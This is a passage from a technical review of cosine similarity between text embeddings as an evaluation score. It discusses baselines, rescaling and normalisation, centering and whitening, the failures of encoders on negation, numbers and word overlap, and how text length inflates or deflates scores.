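For the LongCat abstract and the same-question baseline, this is (0.69 − 0.430) / 0.114, or about 2.3. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline pairs | Mean | Standard deviation | z for 0.69 | z for 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different subfields | 0.222 | 0.086 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Same subfield, different question | 0.301 | 0.109 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
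| Same question, different paper | 0.430 | 0.114 | 2.3 | −0.4 |

When the baseline is papers from other subfields, even the Gemma abstract looks like a fairly good match. Any competent abstract of this paper would mention stem cells and stiffness, so that comparison mainly shows that the model got the subject right. The same-question baseline is a better test of whether an abstract recovers the paper's findings.

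The Gemma abstract's low score may be justified. The real abstract reports that growing the cells on soft surfaces suppresses fibrosis-like behaviour, while Gemma's describes these cells as keeping enhanced fibrogenic characteristics, which is close to the opposite. But the score alone doesn't show whether an abstract misreports the paper or accurately describes a different one. One same-question pair, an experiment on stem cells and an opinion article on how cancer spreads, scored 0.500.

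The baseline compares human abstracts with each other, while the leaderboard scores compare model-written abstracts with human ones, and the two kinds of text may differ in style. The leaderboard also reports averages for each model and subfield, which vary much less than individual scores. If a subfield has 20 papers with independent scores, the standard deviation of the average is 0.114/√20, or about 0.025, so dividing the gap by 0.114 would greatly understate how unusual an average is. For these reasons, Ye and colleagues present the baseline as a guide to the scale and don't use it to formally test the leaderboard scores.

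A score far above the baseline also doesn't show that an abstract is accurate. Ye and colleagues point out that the contradiction penalty doesn't apply to fabricated claims that the real abstract never mentions, because nothing there conflicts with them.

A low score can be informative too. The weakest model in the benchmark averaged 0.09 in one subfield, less than half the 0.222 for abstracts from unrelated subfields, so it probably wasn't producing usable abstracts.

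An evaluator can often compute a baseline from existing embeddings. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 language models for new hypotheses that extend a given paper, and found that the answers were similar across models. They also compared hypotheses about different papers to check that the encoder wasn't just placing all scientific text close together.

For papers on AI in materials science, hypotheses from different models about the same paper had an average cosine similarity of 0.64, while hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39. For biology papers, the averages were 0.70 and 0.30. The same-paper averages differ by only 0.06 between the two fields, but they exceed the different-paper averages by 0.25 in materials science and 0.40 in biology.

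This baseline shows that the encoder can tell papers apart, but not that the models lack diversity, because hypotheses about one paper share its subject whoever writes them. A better comparison would be the scores between hypotheses written by different human scientists who had read the same paper.

### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

A baseline corrects for the general level of the scores, but it can't help if training leaves the cosines arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that this happens in some linear models. The paper studied matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict which items, such as films, a user will like. The model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. People often use the cosine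 between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0, and a user has the vector (3, 2). The user's predicted interest is 3 + 2 = 5 for the first item and 3 − 2 = 1 for the second. If we double the first position of every item vector and halve it in every user vector, the items become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the user becomes (1.5, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Halving the items' first position and doubling the user's would instead make the cosine −0.6, again without changing any prediction.

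Whether training settles on one of these versions depends on the regularisation, a penalty in the loss that keeps the model from fitting noise. One of the two penalties that Steck and colleagues compare applies only to the product of the user and item factors. Rescaling leaves that product unchanged, so every version has the same loss and the data can't determine which cosine is right. In one special case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so that each item is similar only to itself.

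The other penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. In the example, the squared lengths of the user and the two items add up to 17 in the original version, 16.25 after doubling the value in the items' first position, and 42.5 after halving it. The loss therefore differs between the versions, and Steck and colleagues show that the cosines of the trained model are unique. Whether they are also the best measure of similarity remains an open question.

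To see how much this matters, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of true similarity for real items. With the penalty on the product, three reasonable choices of scale gave very different similarities between items.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where developers combine several kinds of regularisation, but they don't demonstrate this. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that any linear change to the embeddings that a later step can undo preserves their information but can alter their cosines.

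The main version of Sentence-BERT is an example outside recommender systems. Its classifier multiplies each position of the two sentence embeddings, and of their absolute difference, by a weight. If a position doubles in every embedding and the matching weights halve, every predicted label stays the same, but the cosines change. The training loss depends only on the labels, so it is the same for both versions. Even so, cosines from this encoder agreed fairly well with human ratings on the STS benchmark. Training starts from an existing language model, and in practice it can end at a useful scale even if the loss doesn't determine one.

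Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the mathematics of Steck and colleagues but rejects a general warning against cosine, attributing the problem to training on an unrestricted dot product and then scoring with a cosine. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, the model can't rescale positions freely. For example, the item (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and doubling its first position gives (1.41, 0.71), whose length of 1.58 isn't allowed. Normalising after training doesn't help, because rescaling (2, 1) and (2, −1) to length 1 leaves their cosine at 0.6.

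The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also list training on cosine similarity as a remedy. As You notes, by April 2025 the embedding services of OpenAI and Google returned vectors of length 1, but that doesn't show whether the training loss used normalised vectors. Bouhsine also argues that the scores of sentence encoders normalised during training reflect genuine semantic relationships, but this doesn't follow from the proof. Removing the freedom to rescale makes the cosine well defined, but what it measures still depends on the training pairs.

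SPECTER's loss depends only on the Euclidean distances between embeddings, so adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't change the loss, but it can change the cosines. For example, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are √2 apart and have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 0, 0) to both gives (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which are still √2 apart but have a cosine of 0.9. This may help explain why SPECTER2 scores crowd together near the top of the scale.

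### Centering and whitening

Centering removes the component that the embeddings share. The evaluator averages the embeddings of a large collection of texts, subtracts this mean from each embedding, and then computes cosines. For example, the embeddings (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (3, −1, 0) and (3, 0, −1) have mean (3, 0, 0). Before centering, every pair scores 0.8 or 0.9. After centering, the pairs that scored 0.9 score 0, and those that scored 0.8 score −1.

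The mean has to come from a large collection of texts typical of those being compared. If it came from only the first two vectors, it would be (3, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it would leave (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1 instead of 0.

Centering can change which pairs score highest, which a z-score against a fixed baseline cannot do. Take (3, 1, 0) as the query and (3, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) as candidates. Their raw cosines with the query are 0.900 and 0.894. After subtracting (3, 0, 0) from all three vectors, the cosines are 0 and 0.447, so the order reverses. Liu and Shu also found that centering can reverse a genuine effect when the evaluator rescales the vectors to length 1 afterwards.

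After centering, whitening transforms the embeddings so that every position has the same variance and no two positions are correlated. Suppose four centered embeddings are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The cosine between the first two is 15/17, or 0.88, because the first position varies four times as much as the second and dominates the score. Dividing each position by its standard deviation, 4 and 1, turns these two embeddings into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.

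Whitening is the same kind of rescaling that Steck and colleagues analysed. It sets the scale by the convention that every direction should count equally. This suits an encoder whose strongest directions hold generic features of the text, but it can do harm if those directions hold the differences in meaning that matter.

Full whitening also needs a lot of data. For embeddings with 768 positions, the evaluator has to estimate 295,296 variances and covariances. With 768 texts or fewer, the sample embeddings don't vary at all in some directions, so whitening would have to divide by zero.

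Choi used a simpler procedure, which subtracts the mean, removes the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and divides each position by its standard deviation. The median cosine between transport papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010, although the removed direction had accounted for only 9.6% of the variance.

A lower median doesn't necessarily mean better matching. Choi also tested whether similarity could predict which researchers would later write a paper together. Precision was one to two percentage points higher with raw SPECTER2 scores than with corrected scores combined with subject and journal information. The test used only each researcher's 20 nearest neighbours, and Choi explains that anisotropy preserves the order of the closest neighbours. Choi still used the corrected scores to group researchers by topic and map the field, because almost every pair looked similar with raw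 scores.

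## Does the score follow the meaning or the wording?

A baseline shows whether a score is high for a particular encoder, but not why. Two texts can score high because they make the same claim or because they use the same words. Shared meaning and shared wording usually go together, but changing a word or two can reverse a statement, and a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

The usual measure of lexical overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that occur in both texts by the number that occur in either. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share four words out of five, so their index is 0.8.

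The table compares four kinds of edit with a restatement of the same sentence. The sentences about the mystery and the snake come from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), and the two about Alice's stake come from *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The other examples are invented.

| Edit | Original | Edited | Jaccard | Restated | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
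| Negation | But at the moment it is a complete mystery | But it is not a complete mystery at the moment | 0.90 | Currently, it remains an enigma | 0.08 |
| Swapped roles | The snake bites the tiger | The tiger bites the snake | 1.00 | A tiger is being bitten by a serpent | 0.10 |
| Changed number | Investor Alice owns a 20% stake | Investor Alice owns a 5% stake | 0.71 | A fifth of the company belongs to Alice | 0.17 |
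| Weakened obligation | Staff must report every fall | Staff should report every fall | 0.67 | Employees are required to notify us whenever someone falls | 0.00 |

Any metric that counts shared words will score the edited sentence above the restatement in every row, so an embedding score is an improvement only if it ranks the restatement higher.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares two sentences with the reference headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One is a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 for similarity to the headline on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is a simple negation of the headline. Of nine recent general-purpose encoders, eight gave the negation the higher cosine, and the ninth gave both sentences 0.95. One of the eight, gte-base-en-v1.5,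 scored the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

Cao then ran the comparison on the training pairs of the STS benchmark. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the negation or the second sentence was closer to the original. The negation was closer for 99% of the pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity, 52% of those rated 0.6 to 0.8, and 23% of those rated above 0.8. The encoders therefore placed a sentence and its negation about as close together as two sentences that people call roughly equivalent.

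Cao points out that the benchmark's rating scale is mainly about topic. That result is sensible if the score is also meant to measure topic, but it is a poor one for someone checking whether an answer is correct.

Li and colleagues tested more kinds of edit. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and generates a new sentence from it. The change may be a negation, a swap of two roles, an antonym, a more general word or a deleted detail. They then ran an inference model, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and kept only the sentences it classed as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of each sample.

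Li and colleagues gave 29 encoders the original sentence, a true paraphrase and the edited sentence. An encoder failed if the edited sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

| Edit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Swapped roles | 21% |
| Deleted detail | 10% |
| More general word | 9% |

The last two rows use an unusual set of sentences, because deleting a detail seldom produces a contradiction. In one case that passed the filter, the deleted detail was the "not" in "The reason for the crash is not known".

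How often an encoder fails depends heavily on the wording of the paraphrase. Li and colleagues used two collections. In PAWS, the paraphrases mostly rearrange the words of the original, and the average Jaccard index between paraphrase and original is 0.90. In the other collection, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and the average is 0.40. The table gives the AUROC for telling true paraphrases from edited sentences.

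| Encoder | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| LaBSE | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| SPECTER | 0.81 | 0.40 |

All 29 encoders did worse on the ChatGPT paraphrases, and the six that scored below 0.5 tended to rate a contradiction above a true paraphrase. Li and colleagues tested the original SPECTER, not SPECTER2. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on scientific titles and abstracts, and these are everyday sentences. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two collections contain different sentences as well as different kinds of paraphrase.

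### Numbers

Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answer with a 20% stake is right and the one with a 5% stake is wrong. Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was highest, at 62%, for numbers such as 0.8, and no better than guessing for four-digit integers.

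This test is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, because the encoder has to place 20% on the correct side of a threshold. But Deng and colleagues also got poor results from a simpler experiment. They took a sentence about a shareholding, filled in every number from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. The cosines were all close to 1. They were lower when the encoder received only the numbers, which suggests that the rest of the sentence accounts for most of the embedding.

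Even when a number is embedded on its own, its spelling often affects the cosine more than its value does. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that two popular encoders put "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". They also embedded 100 random numbers with 24 encoders and tested how well the cosines were predicted by the numerical gap and by the edit distance between the written numbers, counted in characters or in tokens. For 19 of the 24 encoders, at least one of the edit distances predicted the cosine better than the numerical gap did. The newer and larger encoders were not clearly better.

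### A design that separates meaning from wording

In most of these tests, the sentence with the wrong meaning also has the higher lexical overlap. Overlap is therefore a confounder, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. A low AUROC could mean that the encoder can't detect the reversal, or that it detects it but gives wording more weight. Frias separates meaning from overlap with a 2×2 design, in which each reference sentence gets four variants that combine same or opposite meaning with high or low overlap.

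The table applies the design to one of Frias's instructions, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The variants are invented, and the Jaccard index is the same within each column.

| | High overlap (0.69) | Low overlap (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the study drug from each patient who reports chest tightness | Anyone complaining of a tight chest must not get the trial medication |
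| Opposite meaning | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone complaining of a tight chest must still get the trial medication |

People who write test cases by hand tend to fill only the bottom left and top right cells, because they reverse a sentence with a small edit and restate it in new words. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an average Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original sentence, and full restatements about 0.06.

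A toy scoring rule shows what this does to the AUROC. Suppose an encoder's cosine is

$$\cos = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{overlap} + 0.1 \times \text{same}$$

where "same" is 1 if the meanings match and 0 if they don't. With an overlap of 0.7 or 0.1, the four cells score as follows.

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Within each column, the sentence with the same meaning always scores higher, so the AUROC for meaning is 1. But if the evaluator compares only natural reversals with natural restatements, the reversal always scores higher, 0.78 to 0.64, and the AUROC is 0. Both results come from the same encoder with different test pairs.

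Frias built 80 pairs this way, 10 per cell for each of two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses agree, and telling whether a rewritten instruction still respects a constraint. Frias tested seven encoders in a total of nine set-ups. With overlap held fixed, the AUROC for meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. With only the natural reversals and restatements, it was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task, and at most 0.040 in the other five.

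The same pairs also show how closely cosine follows wording. With meaning held fixed, cosine separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.975 in all nine set-ups. That figure is so high partly because Frias chose pairs with very different amounts of overlap. When the difference was smaller, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, did much better than chance on the hardest comparison, telling a reversal from a paraphrase with equally high overlap. Their AUROC was 0.90 on the hypotheses, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the instructions. But neither had a single cutoff that worked for all pairs. In the toy example, a cutoff of 0.83 separates the two meanings in the high-overlap column but rejects the faithful restatement in the low-overlap column, which needs a cutoff of about 0.59. Any single cutoff gets at least one of the four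 cells wrong. In Frias's data, the best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. At five cutoffs from real software and vendors' advice, the average of the share of agreements accepted and the share of reversals rejected was never above 0.70, and its median was 0.525.

Frias also tested rewritten instructions whose overlap varied freely, using a single encoder on two collections. The AUROC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negations, but only 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities, and 0.00 and 0.13 for "must" weakened to "should". These figures are rough because the collections contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, but they suggest that the other two edits are harder to detect than negation. A check in working software that relied on this encoder had the same weakness.

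The study is small, and Frias is its only author. With 10 pairs per cell, the confidence interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and most intervals for a single encoder at one level of overlap include chance. One person labelled the pairs and one language model wrote them, mostly as short instructions about software or clinical work, so the range from 0.440 to 0.815 may differ on other texts. However, the gap between the two ways of choosing pairs is probably too large for the small sample to explain.

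How often the problem arises depends on how the text was generated. A model that summarises or rewrites a source can copy most of a sentence and get one word wrong, and a short answer can also be wrong by one word. A model that writes an abstract without seeing the reference will rarely match its wording, whether or not the content is right. Most pairs then have low word overlap, and the score's usefulness depends on whether the encoder can tell right content from wrong in those pairs.

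### Is negation missing from the embedding or only outweighed?

These failures could mean either that embeddings can't represent negation or that they represent it so weakly that differences in wording outweigh it in the cosine. A better way of reading the embedding could help only in the second case.

When Frias compared reversals and restatements with matched overlap in wording, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding more than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias's first test, which didn't match overlap, seemed to show the opposite, with the reversal moving the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. But the reversals in that test had an overlap of about 0.72, and the restatements about 0.06. Frias suggests that tests with unmatched overlap may be the origin of the belief that embeddings can't represent negation.

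Studies of encoders that match images with captions look at the vectors directly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of a phrase from the embedding of the same phrase with "not" in front. The difference points in a similar direction for different phrases, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them, so the encoder does register "not" in a consistent way. The difference is short, though, at 31% of the length of an embedding. If both embeddings have length 1, their cosine is

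$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} \approx 0.95$$

so a phrase and its negation still look almost identical.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines CLIP, a widely used encoder of this kind. A simple linear classifier applied to the fourth layer of CLIP's text network could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier can do this by detecting a word such as "not", so the result doesn't show that the network represents what the word applies to. Negation was also easier to detect in the middle layers than in the last ones, so some of this information may be lost before the final embedding.

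Cao tested the second reading on text encoders by changing how much each position of the embedding counts. A cosine is a sum of contributions, one from each position. For every position k, Cao computed its contribution to the cosine with a paraphrase minus its contribution to the cosine with a negation, and averaged the result over many examples to get v̄ₖ. After dividing these averages by the largest of them, Cao gave each position the weight

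$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar{v}_k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar{v}_i}}$$

where a larger a gives more weight to the positions that help to separate paraphrases from negations. The encoder itself stays unchanged.

With these weights, eight general-purpose encoders scored the paraphrase above a simple negation in 82% of cases, up from 77%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point out of 100. The same weights helped less on SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negation with antonyms and offers three candidate paraphrases. Accuracy there rose from 59% to 61%, compared with 33% for guessing. When Cao learned new weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, accuracy on the rest of the test reached 74%. So the embeddings hold usable information about negation that plain cosine underweights, but the right weights depend on the kind of negation.

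For numbers, embeddings seem more likely to lack the needed information than to weight it badly. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to predict the real distance between two measurements from the difference between their embeddings. This should have helped a lot if the information were present but badly weighted. However, the average Kendall's tau with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and no encoder got above 0.52. A more complex model might recover more.

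The problem is worse in longer texts, where one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about research grants, which says that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the encoder SONAR, and negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the scores of negated sentences with those of sentences whose wording had been "fuzzed". The overlap between the two sets of scores was only 0.02 in the best case, but it was 0.98 for a Sentence-BERT model on a collection of longer sentences.

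Larger models don't necessarily solve this. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared older encoders with embeddings taken from large language models in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. In both groups, antonyms and negations moved the embeddings less than the change in meaning would warrant, which the researchers suspect is due to the high word overlap.

### Repairs and how they did on new data

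Frias tried three repairs on the two collections of rewritten instructions. The first switched to mxbai, one of the best encoders in the 2×2 test. The second corrected for overlap with a small model that uses both the cosine and the Jaccard index, with its parameters fitted on the 2×2 pairs. The third replaced the cosine with an inference model that takes both texts as input together. The first two rows of the table give the accuracy of pass or fail decisions, and the last gives AUROC. Chance is 0.5 for both measures.

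| Repair | Frias's first collection | Separately written collection |
|---|---|---|
| Another encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correction for overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The correction for overlap failed because the relation between wording and meaning changed from one collection to the other. In the first, the faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50, while the altered ones averaged about 0.65, so high overlap suggested that a rewrite was altered. In the second, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and overlap no longer helped much to tell the two kinds apart. Frias had predicted before the test that the correction would work. The second collection has only 10 faithful rewrites, and the interval for the inference model's 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest benefit remains possible.

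Retraining the encoder has worked better. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. A hedged version makes the claim with less certainty, as in "I will probably go to school". They paired each negated version with each hedged one, which gave 248,000 training examples. Contrastive training then moved the hedged version's embedding closer to the original's and the negated version's embedding further away.

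They started from all-mpnet-base-v2. The table gives its cosines between "Global warming is real" and three other sentences, before and after the new training.

| Content of the other sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial, calling the warming a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt, on the ground that the evidence is too thin | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

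Before the training, the flat denial scored higher than the emphatic agreement. Afterwards, the order matched the meaning.

The gains carried over to tests with other texts. On NevIR, the encoder has to match each of two contrasting queries to the right one of two documents, and guessing gets both right 25% of the time. The share of pairs it got fully right rose from 8% to 41%. On a set of biomedical statements that people had edited to add negations or change the degree of certainty, the Spearman correlation with the intended order rose from 0.16 to 0.47. The encoder is still far from reliable on both tests, and it got worse at other tasks. On a general benchmark, its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 and its sentence similarity score from 80.3 to 77.5.

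The training also counts hedged sentences as matches for unhedged ones, so the encoder learns to place "will probably" close to "will", and nothing in the training pushes "should" away from "must". This suits a search engine, but an evaluator comparing scientific claims may need to distinguish a finding from a possible finding.

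## How much of the score comes from length?

The score depends on the length of the texts as well as their wording. Two texts about different things often score higher if they are long than if they are short, and the end of a very long text may not affect the score.

### Why long texts look alike

When an encoder averages token vectors, whatever the tokens have in common stays in the average, while their differences partly cancel out. Suppose every token vector has a shared part of length 1, identical in all texts, and a part of its own, also of length 1, at a right angle to everything else. In an average of n tokens, the shared part still has length 1, but the squared length of the rest is only 1/n. Two unrelated texts of n and m tokens then have the cosine

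$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/n)(1 + 1/m)}}$$

Suppose an encoder averages token vectors, and each vector is the sum of a part common to all texts and a random part of equal length, independent across tokens. Averaging shrinks the random parts, so the cosine between two unrelated texts of n tokens is about n/(n+1), which is 0.80 for 4 tokens and 0.94 for 16. Real texts don't approach 1 as they get longer, because the tokens of a text also share a topic, which averaging doesn't remove. Without the common part, unrelated texts would score about 0 at any length, so length should matter most for encoders that give random pairs a high cosine.

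Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and computed the average cosine between comments at each length. From 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. The corresponding angle shrank by about 11 degrees with both models, even though the cosine rose more with BGE. With all-mpnet-base-v2, which gives random comments a low cosine, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

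### When the generated text is longer than its reference

Liu and Shu compared comments with other comments from the same forums, but an evaluator compares a generated text with a reference, often of a different length. Under the formula above, unrelated texts of 4 and 16 tokens score 0.87, between the scores for two short texts and two long ones.

Jina AI's *On the Size Bias of Text Embeddings and Its Impact in Search* reports the same order for one of the company's encoders. The test used 1,460 documents averaging 119 words. The average cosine was 0.254 between two random sentences from these documents, 0.276 between a sentence and a document, and 0.343 between two documents. When Jina AI joined the documents in groups of ten, the average between groups was 0.658. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore reject most pairs of single documents and accept nearly all pairs of joined ones.

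Padding an irrelevant answer therefore tends to raise its score, while padding a correct answer tends to lower it, because the extra text moves the answer's embedding away from the reference. The table applies the averaging model to a 4-token reference. In the middle column, the generated text contains those 4 tokens and the rest is other material.

| Length of generated text | Contains the reference | Unrelated to the reference |
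|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 16 tokens | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 64 tokens | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The gap between a match and a non-match shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.01. A cutoff of 0.88 would reject the 16-token unrelated text but accept the 64-token one.

If the encoder had no shared part, the unrelated texts would all score 0, but the texts containing the reference would score 1, 0.50 and 0.25. So if one model writes longer answers than another, the score can be biased for or against it, depending on the encoder and on how many of the answers are correct.

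*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (Foland, 2025) shows how much a good text's score can fall when its length differs from the reference. Foland had a language model summarise 456 paragraphs, then summarise the summaries, and compared each result with the original paragraph using all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The cosine was about 0.86 for summaries half as long as the original, 0.74 at a quarter of the length and 0.63 at an eighth. Foland treats the drop as lost content, which is reasonable for a summary, but a cutoff of 0.8 would reject most of the shorter summaries, however well they covered the main points.

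### Text that the encoder never processes

By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 keeps only the first 384 tokens of an input. SPECTER cuts inputs off at 512 tokens, according to the *allenai-specter* page for its Sentence Transformers version. Ai2's example code for SPECTER2 also cuts them off at 512.

SPECTER2 processes at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words of English, so a title and abstract usually fit. But it processes only about the first fifth of a 2,000-word research proposal written by a language model. Two proposals that share that first fifth but describe different methods later would get identical embeddings, and so identical scores against any reference.

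Even within the limit, the end of a text may count for less than the beginning. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) compares each document's embedding before and after inserting irrelevant text or deleting part of the document. Changes at the start lowered the cosine between the two embeddings by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. In an abstract that opens with background and closes with the result, this gives the background more weight.

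An evaluator can split a long text into pieces and embed each one, but averaging those embeddings brings back the length effect. Matching the pieces one by one, as Ye and colleagues did with sentences, avoids both problems.

### Length, or the number of subjects?

If averaging were the only step, repeating a text would not change its embedding, because a hundred copies of the same token vectors have the same average as one copy. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, tested whether real encoders behave this way. They trained MiniLM, a small language model, contrastively on pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, 98.5% of which had fewer than 30 tokens.

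The questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when the researchers repeated each question 100 times. The same repetition raised the cosine from 0.50 to 0.63 for "what is natural language processing?" and "what is computational linguistics?", which are much closer in meaning. Repetition therefore cut the gap between the two pairs from 0.44 to 0.21. It also generally raised the cosines of sentence pairs from the STS benchmark.

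Part of the explanation is attention, the step in which the network updates each token's vector with a weighted average of the others. The input begins with a special token, which the researchers didn't repeat. Suppose this token gets 20% of the attention, an important word 60% and a minor word 20%. With more copies of the words, the special token's share shrinks towards zero, and the words' shares, each summed over its copies, rise towards 75% and 25%. The important word gains most, so the other tokens' vectors move closer to its vector.

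That makes the tokens within one text more alike, but it doesn't explain why two different questions converge. Xiao and colleagues point to the training data as the cause. Their encoder spread its embeddings evenly only for texts of the lengths it was trained on, and the embeddings of longer texts crowded together. In MiniLM before the contrastive training, repetition lowered the cosines instead. The rise from 0.06 to 0.42 is therefore a reason for caution with encoders trained only on short texts, and cosines from other encoders may rise much less.

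Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that length is not the main cause. They blame pooling combined with "semantic shift", their term for changes of subject within a text. Their first theorem concerns a text of k sentences, each with an embedding of length 1, whose average is the text's embedding:

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}}$$

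C_pair is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the embeddings of two sentences in the text, and C_mean is the average distance between a sentence's embedding and the whole text's embedding. Ten sentences that make nearly the same point, with a C_pair of 0.1, have a C_mean of about 0.05. Ten varied sentences with a C_pair of 0.5 have a C_mean of about 0.26, so the text's embedding represents each of them less well.

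To separate length from content, Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences by repeating them, adding the sentences that followed them, or adding random sentences from the same collection. With the encoder bge-large and sentences from scientific abstracts, repeating a sentence ten times made the embeddings only slightly more crowded. Combining it with nine random sentences had about three times the effect.

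When a sentence was lengthened by repetition, a search for the original almost always still found the lengthened version first. With ten consecutive sentences it did so in about 42% of cases, and with ten random ones in about 57%.

The repetition results are good evidence that bge-large responds only mildly to length alone. But the measure of semantic shift depends on length, because it multiplies the average distance between sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences, and that sum grows with each sentence added. If all the sentences are 0.4 apart, the shift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 for five sentences and 9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.44 for ten. So in ordinary prose a longer text nearly always has more shift, and both explanations lead to the same prediction.

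The search results also don't fully fit the theory. Random sentences produced more shift than consecutive ones in the abstracts, but the search failed more often with consecutive ones. The design may explain this, because each run of ten consecutive sentences shared nine with the next run, which made the two hard to tell apart.

Liu and Shu's truncation test also can't settle whether length or content raises the scores, because the first 10 words of a comment make fewer points than the first 150. Jina AI also attributes the effect to content, reasoning that longer texts say more, and predicts that repeating a document wouldn't raise its scores. Xiao and colleagues' result shows that this prediction doesn't hold for every encoder. Gao and colleagues add that texts of equal length can still differ in how much their scores are inflated. A review that covers six topics is more prone to inflation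 than an abstract of the same length about one experiment.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, attribute the effect of length to attention. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that attention smooths out the differences between tokens more strongly as a text gets longer. The loss of information can be large. Accuracy in classifying film reviews from their BGE embeddings fell from 75.6% for reviews under 100 tokens to 59.0% for those of 400 to 500. However, when they sharpened the attention weights to counter the smoothing, scores improved by only 0.94% on a general benchmark and 1.10% on a benchmark of long texts. Attention is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, unless the correction was too weak.

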